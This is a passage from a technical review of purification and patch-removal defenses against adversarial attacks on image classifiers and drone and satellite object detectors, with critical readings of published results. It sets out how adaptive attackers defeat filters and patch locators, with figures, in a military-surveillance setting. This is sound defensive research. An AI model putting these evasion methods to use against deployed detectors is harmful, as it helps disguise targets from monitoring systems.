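Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy here because the attacks used only images that the classifier had labeled correctly. Despite the high averages, BIM defeated 4-bit color almost completely while changing pixels by only about one brightness level. As in the rounding example in the previous section, some pixels cross a threshold, and with 4-bit color each of them jumps by 17 levels.

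Xu and colleagues did not recommend a squeezer on its own as a defense. They used squeezers mainly to detect attacks, by classifying the image before and after squeezing and comparing the two lists of class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(g(x)) \rVert_1$$

The score is 0 when the two lists are identical and 2 when the classifier assigns all probability to a different class each time. With several squeezers, the system takes the highest score and rejects the image if that score is above a threshold chosen to reject at most 5% of clean images. On ImageNet, a combination of 5-bit color, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means detected 85.9% of successful attacks overall, but only 64.4% of those from BIM and 43.4% of those from the fast gradient sign method.

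This comparison is harder to use with an object detector, which returns a set of boxes that may differ between the two runs. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) extends feature squeezing from whole images to regions. If each region had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a VisDrone image with 41 objects would produce at least one 88% of the time.

### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice. An ordinary perturbation often consists of such detail. Compression and decompression work as follows:

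1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two color channels. It usually also halves the width and height of the color channels.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
3. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the 64 pixel values of each block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly the block contains one wave pattern, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard.
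4. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. This is called quantization, and it causes most of the loss.
5. The decoder multiplies by the same step sizes and reverses the transform.

Quantization changes a coefficient $c$ with step size $q$ into

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

The quality setting determines the step sizes. In the standard table for the brightness channel, quality 50 gives a step of 16 for uniform brightness and 99 for the finest pattern. Quality 75 halves these steps, and quality 25 doubles them.

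Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard of +4 and −4 brightness levels to a flat gray block. This adds about 26 to the highest-frequency coefficient, which is about a quarter of a quantization step at JPEG quality 50. The change rounds to zero, as do the smaller changes to other coefficients, and the checkerboard disappears. If the attacker instead brightens the whole block by 4 levels, the coefficient for average brightness rises by 32, which is exactly two steps of 16, so the change is fully preserved.

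The result also depends on where a coefficient falls relative to the quantization step. At quality 75, the quantization step for the highest frequency is 50. The checkerboard's coefficient of 26 is just over half of that, so it rounds up to 50. The milder compression therefore nearly doubles the amplitude of the checkerboard that quality 50 removed.

### Total variation minimization

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. Along a row of 100 pixels, a pattern alternating between +4 and −4 has 99 jumps of 8, for a total variation of 792. A gradual brightening by 30 levels across the same row has a total variation of 30, even though it changes most pixels by more.

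Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, turned this measure into a purifier. It first discards each pixel value at random with a probability of one half. It then looks for an image $z$ that matches the remaining values while having little total variation:

$$\min_z \; \lVert M \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the purifier kept a pixel value and 0 elsewhere, and λ, set to 0.03, controls the strength of the smoothing. The second term fills the gaps from neighboring pixels and flattens fine patterns in the pixels that remain. The purifier must solve this problem separately for each image, so it is much slower than JPEG or a small median filter.

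Guo and colleagues tested total variation minimization on ImageNet against attackers who knew the classifier's weights but were unaware of the purifier. It brought accuracy back to between 30% and 40%, compared with 76% on clean images. Training the classifier on purified images worked better, but it requires the operator to change the model.

Attackers have ways around the method's randomness and its lack of a usable gradient, as the previous section explained, although both were expected to keep it hard to attack.

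### Fog that survives filtering

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant test on overhead images. Its attack, FogFool, adds artificial fog to an image to make a scene classifier choose the wrong label. The fog starts as six layers of Perlin noise, a computer graphics method for drawing natural-looking random textures, with the layers ranging from broad banks to fine wisps. The attack then adjusts the fog in 20 gradient steps, smoothing it slightly after each one.

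The final image is 60% fog layer and 40% original. Fog this dense is visible, but without the gradient steps, most of the classifiers kept over 90% of their normal accuracy.

Zhuang and colleagues compared FogFool with PGD and AutoAttack on UC Merced, a set of aerial images in 21 land-use classes with pixels about 30 cm wide. They applied JPEG at quality 50 and total variation minimization with Guo and colleagues' settings. The attacker knew the classifier's weights but did not account for the filters. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack turned into errors, for the classifiers that Zhuang and colleagues single out.

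| Classifier and filter | AutoAttack (%) | PGD (%) | FogFool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no filter | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| ResNet50, JPEG at quality 50 | 28.1 | 21.6 | 30.1 |
| DenseNet121, no filter | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| DenseNet121, total variation minimization | 22.8 | 23.8 | 68.3 |

They attribute FogFool's resistance to its smoothness. Broad fog changes neighboring pixels by similar amounts, so most of the change falls in JPEG coefficients with small quantization steps and adds little total variation, like the uniform brightening and the gradual ramp in the examples above.

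The explanation fits the total variation minimization result much better than the JPEG result. Under JPEG, FogFool lost most of its success and beat AutoAttack by only two points, or about eight images. A likely reason is that the smoothing between gradient steps is very light, with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels, so changes from the last few steps are still fine enough for JPEG to remove.

Even the 68.3% may overstate how well the attack survives. The fog leaves the scene 40% of its original contrast, and total variation minimization flattens faint detail first, so the filter may cause some of the errors. Random fog put through the same filter would be a useful control. Zhuang and colleagues also don't report accuracy on clean images with the filters applied, so the filters could account for some of the remaining errors under PGD and AutoAttack.

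Smoothness also seems to help when the attacker doesn't know which classifier is in use. On NWPU-RESISC45, a larger set of overhead scenes, fog optimized on three classifiers fooled five others 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 76.3% for the best conventional attack. Related attacks use cloud shapes against salient object detection. Optimized fog looks natural, but it is a digital attack because nobody can arrange real fog to match a computed pattern.

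### Attacks that account for the filters

FogFool still works after smoothing, although it was not designed to, and an attacker who knows the filter can do better. Xu and colleagues give a simple example for 1-bit color, which turns every pixel black or white. If the attacker sets each pixel just above or just below the halfway point, people see a uniform gray image, but the filter turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

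*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tests feature squeezing against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the squeezers. The attacker includes the median filter in the gradient calculation. Color reduction gives no gradient, so the attacker optimizes without it, checks after every step whether the color-reduced image fools the classifier, and restarts from random points to get more chances of success.

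To attack the complete detection system, they optimized the original and smoothed versions together and kept images whose scores stayed below the threshold. At the recommended settings, they succeeded on every image they tried from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The table gives their average distances as the equivalent change to every pixel value.

| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Average change needed (brightness levels) |
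|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 0.9 |
| 3-bit color | 4.3 |
| Detection with both squeezers | 2.8 |

The median filter gave no protection. On handwritten digits, a 5 × 5 filter halved the change the attack needed. Color reduction seems to help a little, but the 4.3 levels measured for it alone are probably an overestimate. Images that pass the combined system must get similar predictions with and without color reduction, so nearly all of them should also defeat color reduction alone, and they needed only 2.8 levels. The detection system also scored the attacked images as more normal than clean ones, with an average of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

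Athalye and colleagues used BPDA's stand-in gradients to reduce the accuracy of defenses, including those by Guo and colleagues, to 0%. The attack's typical change was only about 1.3 brightness levels per pixel.

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) repeated the BPDA test on six existing defenses. After 50 rounds of the attack, accuracy was below 5% with JPEG, total variation minimization and reduced color depth. A version of JPEG with altered quantization kept about 40%. The paper also proposed random distortions that resist the attack better. It attributed their success to how much they change the image, which makes BPDA's approximation of the defense inaccurate. This weakness is specific to one attack, and a better approximation might remove it.

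An attacker can easily build a better differentiable approximation of JPEG. The color conversion and the cosine transform are smooth, so their gradients can be calculated exactly and only the rounding has to be approximated. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which adds perturbations to photographs to prevent their use in deepfakes, found that the gradient was exactly zero at every quality setting with ordinary rounding, and nonzero at every pixel with the approximation.

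None of these adaptive tests used an overhead detector, but the weakness is in the filters. An attacker can calculate or approximate a filter's gradients in the same way whichever model follows it. Operators should therefore assume that a fixed filter will not stop an attacker who knows about it.

### Compression before the attack

A filter can only remove an attack that is already in the image. Drones often compress their footage before transmitting it, but that compression can't remove an attack added in transit.

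Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, argue that compression makes such attacks more effective. Compression discards information that the classifier uses, which reduces the margin between its scores for the correct class and the runner-up. A smaller perturbation can then change the answer. They sampled points around 100 correctly classified images and found that this margin shrank steadily as JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10.

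The order of attack and compression made a large difference in tests on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. A single-step attack reduced one classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%, and JPEG compression afterwards raised it to 45.9%. Compressing the images before the attack resulted in an accuracy of only 8.5%.

However, the amplification is modest when the attacks are equally strong. Under PGD with a budget of about 5 brightness levels, accuracy was 28.5% on uncompressed images and 22.1% on compressed ones, the largest gap for JPEG in that comparison. For six adversarially trained classifiers, the gap was between 4.5 and 8.8 points. Compression lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attack, which could explain much of a gap this size.

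Evans and colleagues describe the budgets as identical throughout, but by default their attack on compressed images uses a budget of 0.02 of the brightness range and ten PGD steps, while their ordinary attack uses 0.008 and five steps. Some of the larger gaps they report may therefore come from the stronger attack.

For a purifier, the order of compression and tampering matters more than the amplification. Compressing images on the drone doesn't protect against tampering in transit, because the tampering happens afterward. The operator would have to compress the images again on arrival, which loses more detail.

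### The cost for small objects

Filters that give little protection also reduce accuracy on clean images, which makes them harder to justify. Evans and colleagues found that JPEG compression at quality 25 lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by 9 to 14 points, depending on the classifier.

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested JPEG compression on two general object detectors with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker builds into a model by controlling its training. In these tests, a small colored square on an object made the detector ignore the object or assign it the wrong class. In the wrong-class tests, the setting most favorable to the defender was quality 25, and the square still worked on more than 60% of objects. No setting substantially reduced the attack's success without also significantly reducing mAP.

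The squares were each a single color and 4 to 24 pixels wide, so they had little fine detail for JPEG to remove. These results are weak evidence about defenses against perturbations, but they show that strong compression harms general detectors on ground-level images.

The harm is probably greater for overhead detectors because their objects are small. A vehicle 10 pixels long is longer than an 8-pixel JPEG block, so the block grid always cuts it into two or three pieces, and JPEG quantizes each piece separately along with the surrounding road. Features such as the windshield are only two or three pixels wide and depend on the coefficients that JPEG quantizes most coarsely. When JPEG stores color at half resolution, each color block covers 16 × 16 image pixels, more than the whole vehicle. By contrast, an object 200 pixels wide spans 25 blocks, and its outline survives the loss of fine detail.

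Smoothing is more limited because it can erase small objects. At one meter per pixel, a car is about two pixels wide and five long. A 3 × 3 median filter shortens it to three pixels. A 5 × 5 filter erases it, because the car fills at most 10 of the 25 pixels in the window.

Total variation minimization also affects small objects most. Keeping an object adds total variation along its edge, while removing it creates a mismatch with the input image over the object's whole area. A vehicle of 10 × 5 pixels has 20 times as much edge per unit of area as an object of 200 × 100 pixels, so the smoothness term is much more likely to flatten it.

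Reducing color depth rounds each pixel separately, so an object's contrast matters more than its size. With 4-bit color, a gray car 10 brightness levels lighter than the road has about a 40% chance of rounding to the same level as the road and disappearing. Otherwise, the difference grows to 17 levels.

Objects in CIFAR-10 are at most 32 pixels wide, so the dataset allows a rough check on these arguments. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a 2 × 2 median filter raised the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.2% to 10.7%. On the larger ImageNet images, the same filter raised it from 30.3% to 34.6%. The two datasets also differ in other ways, and a detector has to locate objects as well as classify them.

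An operator can measure the accuracy lost to filtering without an attack, by running the detector on clean overhead images at several filter settings and comparing average precision for objects under 16 pixels with that for larger ones.

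## Finding and painting over patches on tanks in satellite images

The filters in the previous section change the whole image, and most of them do little against a patch. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) tested several on ImageNet photographs with a patch covering 2% of the image. The patch lowered a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. Total variation minimization raised it only to 14.5%, and even very strong JPEG compression raised it only to 53.1%. A 3 × 3 median filter did best, at 63.9%. A patch remover tries to change only the patch, which should also spare small objects elsewhere in the image.

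Xue, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a patch remover for satellite images in *A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection*, and called it the first defense for object detection in optical remote sensing. It locates patches by their colored edges, paints over them with a generative network, and passes the result to a detector trained on partly hidden objects. The method therefore requires retraining the detector, which most people choose purifiers to avoid.

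### Locating a patch by its colored edges

At the edge of a road or a shadow, the red, green and blue channels usually change together. Optimized patches tend to contain blotches of strong color, and at their edges one channel may change sharply while another stays flat. The locator looks for such edges:

1. For each color channel, it measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, horizontally and vertically, and scales the results to between 0 and 1. This "image gradient" compares neighboring pixels and has nothing to do with the loss gradient that an attacker follows.
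2. It compares the three channels' gradients, $g_R$, $g_G$ and $g_B$, and adds up the differences:

$$e = |g_R - g_G| + |g_B - g_G| + |g_B - g_R|$$

3. It adds 1 to $e$, cubes the result to make strong values stand out, rescales the whole map to between 0 and 1, and keeps the pixels above 0.25.
4. It expands each remaining pixel into a 5 × 5 block so that neighboring ones join up, and discards connected regions of fewer than 20 pixels.
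5. It draws a rectangle around each region that is left and treats everything inside as a patch.

The sum $e$ is twice the difference between the largest and smallest of the three gradients. Where a dark gray road with a brightness of 60 in every channel meets pale concrete at 140, all three channels change by 80, so $e$ is zero. Where a red stripe (200, 40, 40) meets a dark one (40, 40, 40), only the red channel changes, by 160, so $e$ is 320 before scaling.

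### Filling the hole

Blanking out the rectangle is not enough when the patch lies on a tank, because this also hides part of the tank from the detector. Xue and colleagues also rejected a classical inpainting method that spreads color inward from the edge of the hole, because it left smooth smears without texture.

They used an existing pair of generative networks instead. One roughly fills in the missing content, and the other refines the result, partly by copying features from similar-looking areas around the hole. The second network was trained to reproduce the original pixels and to fool two discriminator networks, which were applied to the filled area and the whole image. To save time, the generative networks process only a window five times as wide and high as the patch.

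The networks were trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of ground-level photographs. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that tanks in satellite images are small and blurry, so their surroundings give the networks little information. They also acknowledge that the detector becomes much less confident about faint tanks after inpainting.

To compensate, they trained the detector with random erasing. In half of the training batches, they painted a white rectangle over 2% to 20% of a tank's box, so the detector learned to recognize tanks from the parts still visible.

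### Results on 100 test images

The dataset contains 1,000 Google Earth images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, each showing 1 to 20 tanks. Xue and colleagues used 900 for training and 100 for testing, with "tank" as the only class. They optimized patches against YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with full knowledge of the detector and digitally pasted them onto the tanks. The table gives results at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

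| Detector | Clean images, no defense (AP, %) | Attacked, no defense (AP, %) | Attacked, with the cascade (AP, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 68.59 | 0 | 66.48 |
| YOLOv4 | 97.59 | 0 | 95.42 |

Judging by the recall figures, the test images contain 428 tanks. YOLOv3 found 299 of them in the clean images and 291 in the attacked and repaired ones, while YOLOv4 found 420 and 411. YOLOv3 lost more at a stricter confidence threshold of 0.9, where its AP fell from 32.7% to 26.4%. This would be expected if inpainting leaves tanks recognizable but less distinct.

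Xue and colleagues set an overlap (IoU) threshold of 0.5 for YOLOv3 but only 0.2 for YOLOv4, without giving a reason. If this threshold decides whether a box matches a tank, a YOLOv4 box can be off by two-thirds of the tank's width and still count as correct.

The threshold may instead be the setting for non-maximum suppression. As it rose from 0.35 to 0.9 for YOLOv3, recall on clean images stayed at exactly 76.87% while precision fell from 91% to 47%. Stricter matching should have lowered recall too, whereas weaker suppression leaves duplicate boxes, which lower only precision. If the threshold does control suppression, the paper never states how closely a box had to match. Either way, the two detectors' scores are not comparable.

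### Unattacked images and the retrained detector

Xue and colleagues aimed to restore detection under attack and preserve it on unattacked images, but they tested only whether the defense restores detection. Their scores on clean images come from the detector without the defense, and none of their tables shows results for the full cascade on images without patches.

Taken literally, the published settings would make the cascade paint over at least one spot in almost every color image, even if the image contains no patch. Because the locator rescales its map for each image, the most colorful edge always scores exactly 1 and passes the threshold of 0.25. Expanding even a single pixel to a 5 × 5 block produces a region of 25 pixels, which is above the 20-pixel minimum. This does no harm if the spot is a blue roof, but it could hide a brightly marked vehicle. An operator would need to know how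 often that happens, since most images contain no patch.

It is also unclear how much of the recovery comes from retraining the detector. Xue and colleagues plot recall and AP with and without random erasing and describe the gap as large, but they give no figures. They don't test the retrained detector on attacked images without the locator and inpainting. Nearly square erased areas worked best, which they attribute to their patches being square. They conclude that patches of other shapes would need different training settings, so the defender has to guess the shape in advance.

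Retraining may also have improved the detector in general. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, YOLOv3 with the full defense scored slightly higher on attacked images (78.87%) than the undefended detector on clean ones (78.65%). YOLOv4's precision rose from 76.6% to 79.2% in the same comparison. Painting over a patch can't reveal more of a tank than the original image showed, so these gains come from either chance or a better detector. If the detector is better, the reported loss of about two points understates how much the attack and inpainting hurt detection.

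Xue and colleagues also tested patches placed beside the tank. Inpainting then has nothing on the tank to restore, so detection should recover almost fully if the locator is accurate. They describe the result as almost the same as with the patch on the tank, but at the 0.6 threshold YOLOv3 reached an AP of only 57.4%, nine points lower, and found 39 fewer tanks. They suggest that the detector loses some of the tank's features when it pools neighboring pixels. The drop could also occur because the rectangles spill over onto the tank, or because the detector was trained only on holes within tanks.

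### Blurred and resized patches

In all these tests, the attacker knew the detector but ignored the cascade. Xue and colleagues came closest to challenging the locator by blurring a less conspicuous patch, which weakens its edges. The table shows YOLOv3's AP at the 0.6 threshold. On clean images, it was 68.6%.

| Blur radius (pixels) | Attacked, no defense (AP, %) | Attacked, with the cascade (AP, %) |
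|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 59.3 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 17.1 | 63.1 |

The cascade worked well against all four. The patch, usually 20% of the tank's width and height, was also tested at 10%, 30% and 40%. Detection recovered less with larger patches because the inpainting network had less of the tank to work from. Smaller patches were harder to locate but did less harm.

These tests show that the locator can still find a patch after some blurring or resizing. They are not adaptive attacks, because they change a finished patch without feedback from the locator. An adaptive attacker would penalize high values of $e$ while optimizing the patch.

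The attacker could also exploit the threshold, which is relative to the strongest value of $e$ in the image. If that value is 2, the maximum, a pixel needs at least 0.96 to pass. A vividly striped tarpaulin elsewhere in the scene could therefore raise the threshold above the values of a moderately colorful patch on the tank. The cascade would then paint over the tarpaulin and leave the patch. Xue and colleagues tried neither attack.

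### How two earlier patch removers failed

The cascade takes its gradient map from local gradients smoothing, the defense that Naseer and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. Their method computes a single map $g(x)$ of how sharply neighboring pixels differ and divides it into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels. Where a block's average exceeds 0.1, it darkens the pixels in proportion to the map:

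$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda\, g(x))$$

With λ = 2.3, any pixel in such a block with a gradient above about 0.43 turns black. This restored accuracy to 70.9% against the patch that had reduced it to 11.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 75.6% to 71.1%.

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, located patches with a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most influence the classifier's prediction. In an attacked image, these pixels form a dense cluster on the patch, and the defense blanks out dense clusters. In a clean image, the most influential pixels often belong to the object, so the defense can blank out part of it. Hayes measured a drop in clean accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4% on 400 photographs. Naseer and colleagues, using a different classifier, found a drop from 75.6% to 52.8% on all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation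 set.

Hayes also showed that attackers can beat the defense by scattering the changed pixels. When an attack changed 2% of the pixels, all within a compact region, the defense repaired 98.0% of the attacked images. It repaired 29.9% when the same number of changed pixels were scattered over a quarter of the image, and 4.6% when they could lie anywhere. However, scattered pixels don't form a patch that someone could print and lay on a vehicle.

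In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) beat both defenses with ordinary square patches placed only in the corners of the image. The table gives the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers.

| Defense and patch size | Ordinary attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing, 42 × 42 pixels | 78 | 14 |
| Local gradients smoothing, 60 × 60 pixels | 71 | 3 |
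| Saliency-based removal, 42 × 42 pixels | 56 | 13 |
| Saliency-based removal, 60 × 60 pixels | 45 | 5 |

BPDA with the identity as its stand-in was enough to defeat saliency-based removal. Naseer and colleagues reported that the same attack succeeded only 18% of the time against their own method, compared with 88% without a defense, and took this as evidence of robustness. But the identity is a poor stand-in for an operation that turns much of the patch black. Chiang and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the darkening formula itself. The division into blocks and the threshold have no useful gradient, but the formula's gradient gave the attack enough information.

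### Do overhead patches have to be conspicuous?

Xue and colleagues knew of this result and agreed that an attacker can make a patch smoother to escape a gradient-based locator, but they argued that a smooth patch would not work in overhead images. Targets fill little of such an image, and haze and weather weaken fine detail, so they argued that a patch must have strong, salient features to have any effect.

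Some evidence suggests that plainer patches are less effective. Adhikari and colleagues optimized one of their small aircraft patches to be less colorful, to make it harder for people and automatic defenses to spot, and it hid aircraft much less well than the colorful version. In digital tests with patterned strips around cars, Woo and Lee varied how strongly the optimization favored smoothness. Moderately smooth strips reduced the detector's objectness scores by about 80% on average, while the smoothest, which were almost a single color, reduced them by 47%.

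But smooth patches can still do harm, even though smoothness weakens them. A 47% reduction is more than twice the 21% that strips with a random pattern achieved. In tests by Xue and colleagues, even patches with an 8-pixel blur lowered an undefended YOLOv3's AP to 17.1%.

Color matters more for this locator. In a pure gray pattern, the three channels are identical and their gradients cancel, so $e$ is zero inside the patch however sharp the contrast. The locator could detect such a patch only at its border with colored ground. Xue and colleagues report something similar in their test. With the lightest blur, the locator found mainly the colored center of the patch and missed part of the gray area around it, and the defended AP was the lowest of the four.

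Patches without color can reduce a detector's accuracy in overhead images. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, optimized 24 patches against a detector of cars, vans, trucks and buses in VisDrone drone images. Without patches, the detector's average F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, was 0.55. The most effective of the 24 patches was black and white and reduced it to 0.25. Another black-and-white patch reduced it to 0.38.

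These patches were digital, and nobody has reported running the cascade on them. They are conspicuous to a human eye, but they contradict the assumption that an overhead patch needs strong color. An attacker can avoid strong color without any special technique, by optimizing one brightness value per pixel instead of three color values. Xue and colleagues are therefore right in their reply that evasion requires the attacker to give something up, but they give no good reason to expect the locator to withstand an adaptive attack.

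### Detectors trained to find patches

A defender can also train a network on examples of patches instead of writing a rule for finding them. Van Etten trained one on 1,667 tiles from RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft, with ten patches from earlier research pasted in. The network reached an F1 score of 0.999 at detecting patches in 1,029 test images.

In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a post about this experiment, Van Etten argues that a patch this easy to find is of little concern even if it confuses an aircraft detector. Without any inpainting, the patch detector can run alongside the object detector and raise an alarm when it finds a patch, which reveals the vehicle carrying it.

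The same ten patterns appeared in training and testing, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well the detector finds unfamiliar patches. Van Etten later ran a harder experiment on VisDrone, training a new patch detector on ten of the 24 patches and testing it on all 24. Its F1 averaged 0.75 on the ten training patches and 0.64 on the other fourteen. Most of that gap comes from the two black-and-white patches, on which the detector scored 0.13 and 0.12.

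Van Etten suspects that the two patches escaped detection because the training patches were in color. That may not be the whole explanation, because the detector scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on six other patches in the library with "gray" in their names, two of which were in the training set.

The alarm would have worked for most of the 24 patches in the library. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find, and only four patches left both the vehicle score and the patch score below the original 0.55. However, all 24 came from the same software and targeted the same detector, so even the "unseen" ones resembled the training examples more than an unknown attacker's patch would. Van Etten also did not optimize any of them to evade the patch detector, and the two black-and-white patches that evaded it did so by accident.

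Later work confirms that trained patch detectors have difficulty with unfamiliar patches. *AutoDetect* (2025), on poisoning attacks against military object detectors, describes them as very dependent on the patches in their training data. *PAD* (2024), which deals with ground-level photographs, makes the same criticism and adds that gradient smoothing erases edges instead of the patch when the patch looks natural.

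*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) comes closest to the missing adaptive test for aerial images. It introduces Ad_YOLO+, a modified detector that also detects patches, and reports that Ad_YOLO+ reduced the success of adaptive attacks in AirSim, a drone simulator. The paper also evaluates the detector's provable robustness on data that include VisDrone images. Ad_YOLO+ is not a purifier, because it replaces the operator's detector. Pathak and colleagues keep the detector and restore drone images without first locating patches, so their method does not have to recognize unknown ones.

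## An autoencoder that restores vehicles in drone images

The cascade for satellite images first locates a patch and then fills in the area it covered. Pathak and colleagues combine the two steps in one small autoencoder for drone images. It receives an image with patches on the vehicles and outputs the whole image, ideally with the hidden parts of the vehicles restored. They designed it for drones with little computing power.

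The defense treats a patch as something that blocks the view, whatever its pattern, so in principle the same network should work against both new adversarial patterns and plain coverings.

### Training with ordinary textures

The autoencoder is an Attention U-Net. A U-Net has an encoder that shrinks the image in stages and a decoder that enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from each encoder stage to the matching decoder stage. The attention part multiplies this detail by learned weights, so some areas of the image count more than others. Pathak and colleagues reduced the network to 1.2 million parameters, compared with 7 to 21 million in the detectors it protects. They also replaced the coarsest encoder stage with a finer one, because vehicles in drone images are small.

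Training uses VisDrone images and works as follows:

1. For each labeled vehicle, the training program picks an image from the Describable Textures Dataset, a collection of photographs of patterns such as stripes, dots and woven cloth.
2. It randomly changes the texture's size, angle, color and brightness, and pastes it inside the vehicle's box.
3. The autoencoder processes the patched image and outputs a reconstruction.
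4. The program adjusts the network's weights to bring the reconstruction closer to the original image.

The loss is the squared difference between the original image $x$ and the reconstruction $x^c$, added up over all pixels:

$$L \propto \sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\big(x_{ij}-x^c_{ij}\big)^2$$

The textures stand in for adversarial patches, which often look similar. The training uses no adversarial patches and no detector, so the operator can replace the detector without retraining the autoencoder. But Pathak and colleagues trained the autoencoder on labeled VisDrone vehicles, and they trained all the detectors in their tests on VisDrone vehicles too. An operator looking for ships would have to train a new autoencoder on labeled ships.

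The pixel loss has two weaknesses. First, it favors an average of the plausible values. If the hidden part of a roof is equally likely to be white (brightness 230) or dark (30), the guess with the lowest expected loss is 130, which is wrong either way. Second, it covers the whole image, so errors in a small patch barely affect it. A patch covering a fifth of a 20 × 20 pixel vehicle has 80 pixels, while a 640 × 640 image has 409,600. Getting every pixel in the patch wrong by 50 brightness levels adds only as much loss as an error of 0.7 levels at every pixel in the image.

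Pathak and colleagues describe the result as translucent, with the vehicle showing through where the patch was. Some of the patch's pattern may therefore survive, and Liao and colleagues found with their pixel-trained denoiser that a faint remainder can do a lot of harm.

### Results with seven detectors

Pathak and colleagues tested seven detectors from the SSD, RetinaNet, EfficientDet and YOLOv5 families, which detect cars, vans, buses and trucks in 640 × 640-pixel images. They optimized the patches with full knowledge of the detector's weights and training data, and pasted them in digitally so that each covered 20% of a vehicle's box. The optimization did not account for the autoencoder, so the attack was not adaptive. They used gray patches and random-noise patches as controls.

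| Patch on the vehicles | ASR without the autoencoder (%) | ASR with the autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | 53 | about 46 |
| Random noise | 55 | about 44 |
| Adversarial | 84 | 59 |

These are averages over the seven detectors. For the two controls, Pathak and colleagues give the improvement only as a relative reduction, about 13% for gray patches and 21% for random ones, so the defended figures in the table are calculated from those percentages.

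The autoencoder added about 4% to the processing time per image, without special optimization. Pathak and colleagues don't name the hardware or give absolute times, and the same autoencoder would add a larger percentage to a faster detector. Still, this is little overhead for a purifier. On a large image cut into tiles, the autoencoder and the detector would both run once per tile, so the percentage should stay about the same.

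### Covering a vehicle and confusing the detector

By this measure, the adversarial patch hides 84% of objects and a plain gray square of the same size hides 53%. The patch's pattern therefore accounts for only about 31 percentage points, and any covering of that size would account for the rest.

The gray-patch results also suggest that the autoencoder works more by filtering out adversarial patterns than by restoring vehicles. If it could recover what lies under a patch, gray patches would lose most of their effect, but their ASR falls by only 7 points. The adversarial patches' lead over gray ones shrinks from 31 points to 13, so weakening the pattern accounts for roughly 18 points of the 25-point drop in the adversarial patches' ASR. With random patches as the control, the estimate is about 14 points.

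Pathak and colleagues compared restoration with plain masking. They trained the same kind of network to mark a patch's pixels, then set those pixels to black. They conclude that masking alone is not enough, but the gray control suggests that the problem was how they implemented masking. A locator that found every patch and painted it gray would lower the ASR to about 53%, below the autoencoder's 59%. Their masking network may have missed patches, or black squares may confuse detectors more than gray ones. For future work, they suggest masking the patch and then inpainting it, as the satellite cascade does.

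The 53% is an ASR that Pathak and colleagues average over recall levels and then over the four classes, so it is not the share of vehicles that disappear at one confidence threshold. Averaged over the seven detectors, recall falls less steeply, from 82% without patches to 65% with either control and 40% with adversarial patches.

Averaging over classes gives rare trucks as much weight as common cars, and results differ between the two. *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, gives separate figures for each class. The table shows AP for a small YOLOv5 detector on VisDrone, with patches covering 30% of each box.

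| Class | No patch (AP, %) | Random pattern (AP, %) | Optimized patch (AP, %) | Share of the loss that a random pattern also causes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 87 | 70 | 27 | 28 |
| Truck | 46 | 14 | 3 | 74 |
| Bus | 64 | 25 | 9 | 71 |
| People | 68 | 53 | 3 | 23 |

Covering the vehicle causes most of the drop in detection for trucks and buses, while the pattern causes most of it for cars. Pathak and colleagues found the same tendency and attribute it to the much larger number of cars in VisDrone, which makes detectors better at recognizing a partly hidden car.

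Training data from the site may help in the same way. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a car detector on a few hundred drone images of one car park. A random patch on a car's roof then lowered the detector's average confidence from 0.94 to 0.93, compared with a drop from 0.78 to 0.66 without fine-tuning. Confidence and ASR are different measures, but the result suggests that retraining the detector, where the operator can do so, is a simpler remedy for plain covering than an autoencoder.

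### Small vehicles and large patches

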